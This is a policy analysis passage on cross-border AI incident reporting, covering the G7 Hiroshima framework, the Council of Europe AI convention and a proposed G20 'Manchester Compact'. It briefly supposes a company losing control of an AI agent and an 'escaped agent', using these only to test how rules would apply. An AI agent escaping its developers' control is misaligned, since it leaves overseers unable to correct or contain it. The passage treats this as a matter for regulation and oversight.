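The framework's questions cover seven areas, from risk assessment to research. Those on incidents are about whether an organisation documents its response and how it shares information with others, not about the incidents themselves. If a company described an excellent procedure and lost control of an AI agent a month later, its answers would not need correcting. Companies face no penalty for filing nothing or answering vaguely.

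The framework could still become useful if it included a question on how many AI incidents each company had reported to public authorities in the past year, and to which authorities. British officials would then learn that a company had filed a report in California or Brussels and could ask it for a copy. The G7, including the United States, would have to agree to the change, but the question would create no duty and no regulator, so it should be relatively easy to accept.

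The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty that binds only those that ratify it. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The UK, the EU and the United States all signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. Trump seems unlikely to seek the Senate's consent to ratify it.

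The convention does not require companies to report incidents. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI and to companies acting for them. They must also address the risks from AI in the rest of the private sector, but can choose how. National security is exempt, and so is research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. That condition on testing would fit the case of an escaped agent better than the AI Act's wording does, because it depends on the possible effects of a test and not on whether anyone has placed a model on the market.

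The convention's most relevant provision for the UK and the EU asks the parties to exchange useful information, as appropriate, about AI's significant effects on human rights, including effects that arise in research or in private companies. If a recruitment program rejected applicants from one ethnic group in Dublin and Manchester, an Irish authority could cite this provision as a reason to alert a British one. The words "as appropriate" leave the decision to the authority, and the convention would not override the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. The provision gives officials a reason to set up an information-sharing arrangement, but they would still have to write one.

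### The Manchester Compact

The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the main forum of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. It would cover swift incident reporting by developers, human control of AI, checks by independent experts, and keeping the technology from people who would misuse it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. AISI should publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami later this month, IBTimes UK reported.

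The G20's members include the EU itself as well as the UK, the United States and China, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. The EU could therefore endorse the compact directly. But G20 leaders' declarations do not legally bind their governments, and nobody has yet said which incidents developers would report, to whom or how soon.

Burnham told the United Nations in September that his model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it formed small working groups to agree principles that each country then implemented (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026)). The comparison is partly fair, because the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, which later wrote the FIRE reporting form. But FIRE took about two and a half years from the first consultation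 to the final version, and the UK has less than a year.

China is the other difficulty. When The Economist asked whether Britain could bring the United States and China together on supervising AI, Burnham said, "that feels challenging" (Hornung, in *Burnham*). Russia is also a G20 member, and Burnham has said that British sanctions rule out a visit by Vladimir Putin to Manchester.

### A small core first or a wider agreement first?

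The UK could build a working arrangement with the EU now and invite others to join, or it could first try to agree common rules with the United States and others, as the government prefers.

The best argument for a wider arrangement is that a UK-EU one would leave out the United States, where nearly all the most capable models come from. If Congress passed a reporting law in 2028 with different triggers, the UK and the EU might have to rewrite their own rules. Companies would also rather adapt their procedures once. A joint approach that included the United States could hardly look like an attack on American firms, which matters more to the UK than to the EU because AISI has no legal right to access the models it tests.

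However, a wide agreement can include only what its most reluctant member accepts. The G20 could endorse prompt reporting in principle, but no British authority would send Russia a report on an unpatched flaw in hospital software. Waiting for such an agreement would also let Washington set the timetable, and neither the Trump administration nor the new Congress has a settled plan. The EU already requires incident reporting for the most capable models. The regulations under the British cyber bill have not yet been written, but their definitions will be harder to change once ministers have chosen them.

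A shared definition or reporting form becomes more useful with each country that adopts it, and since it contains no secrets, there is little reason to limit membership. The OECD's format and the Hiroshima framework are the natural places for this work, and the compact could commit G20 members to use them. Confidential exchange needs a smaller group, because each new recipient adds a risk of leaks and gives companies another reason to withhold information.

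Exchange should therefore begin with the small core. The UK and the EU have the beginnings of a legal basis for this in Article 78 and the cyber bill's gateway, and they can start with reports that companies agree to share. They should leave room for an American authority to join by using common fields and not requiring members to adopt the AI Act. New York's office could perhaps take part informally from January 2027, if its lawyers accept that a foreign regulator is a governmental entity.

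Under this order, AISI could lose access to American models if Washington took offence at the core. If a federal reporting law looked likely to pass in 2027, the UK and the EU would do better to wait a few months and settle their triggers with the Commerce Department.
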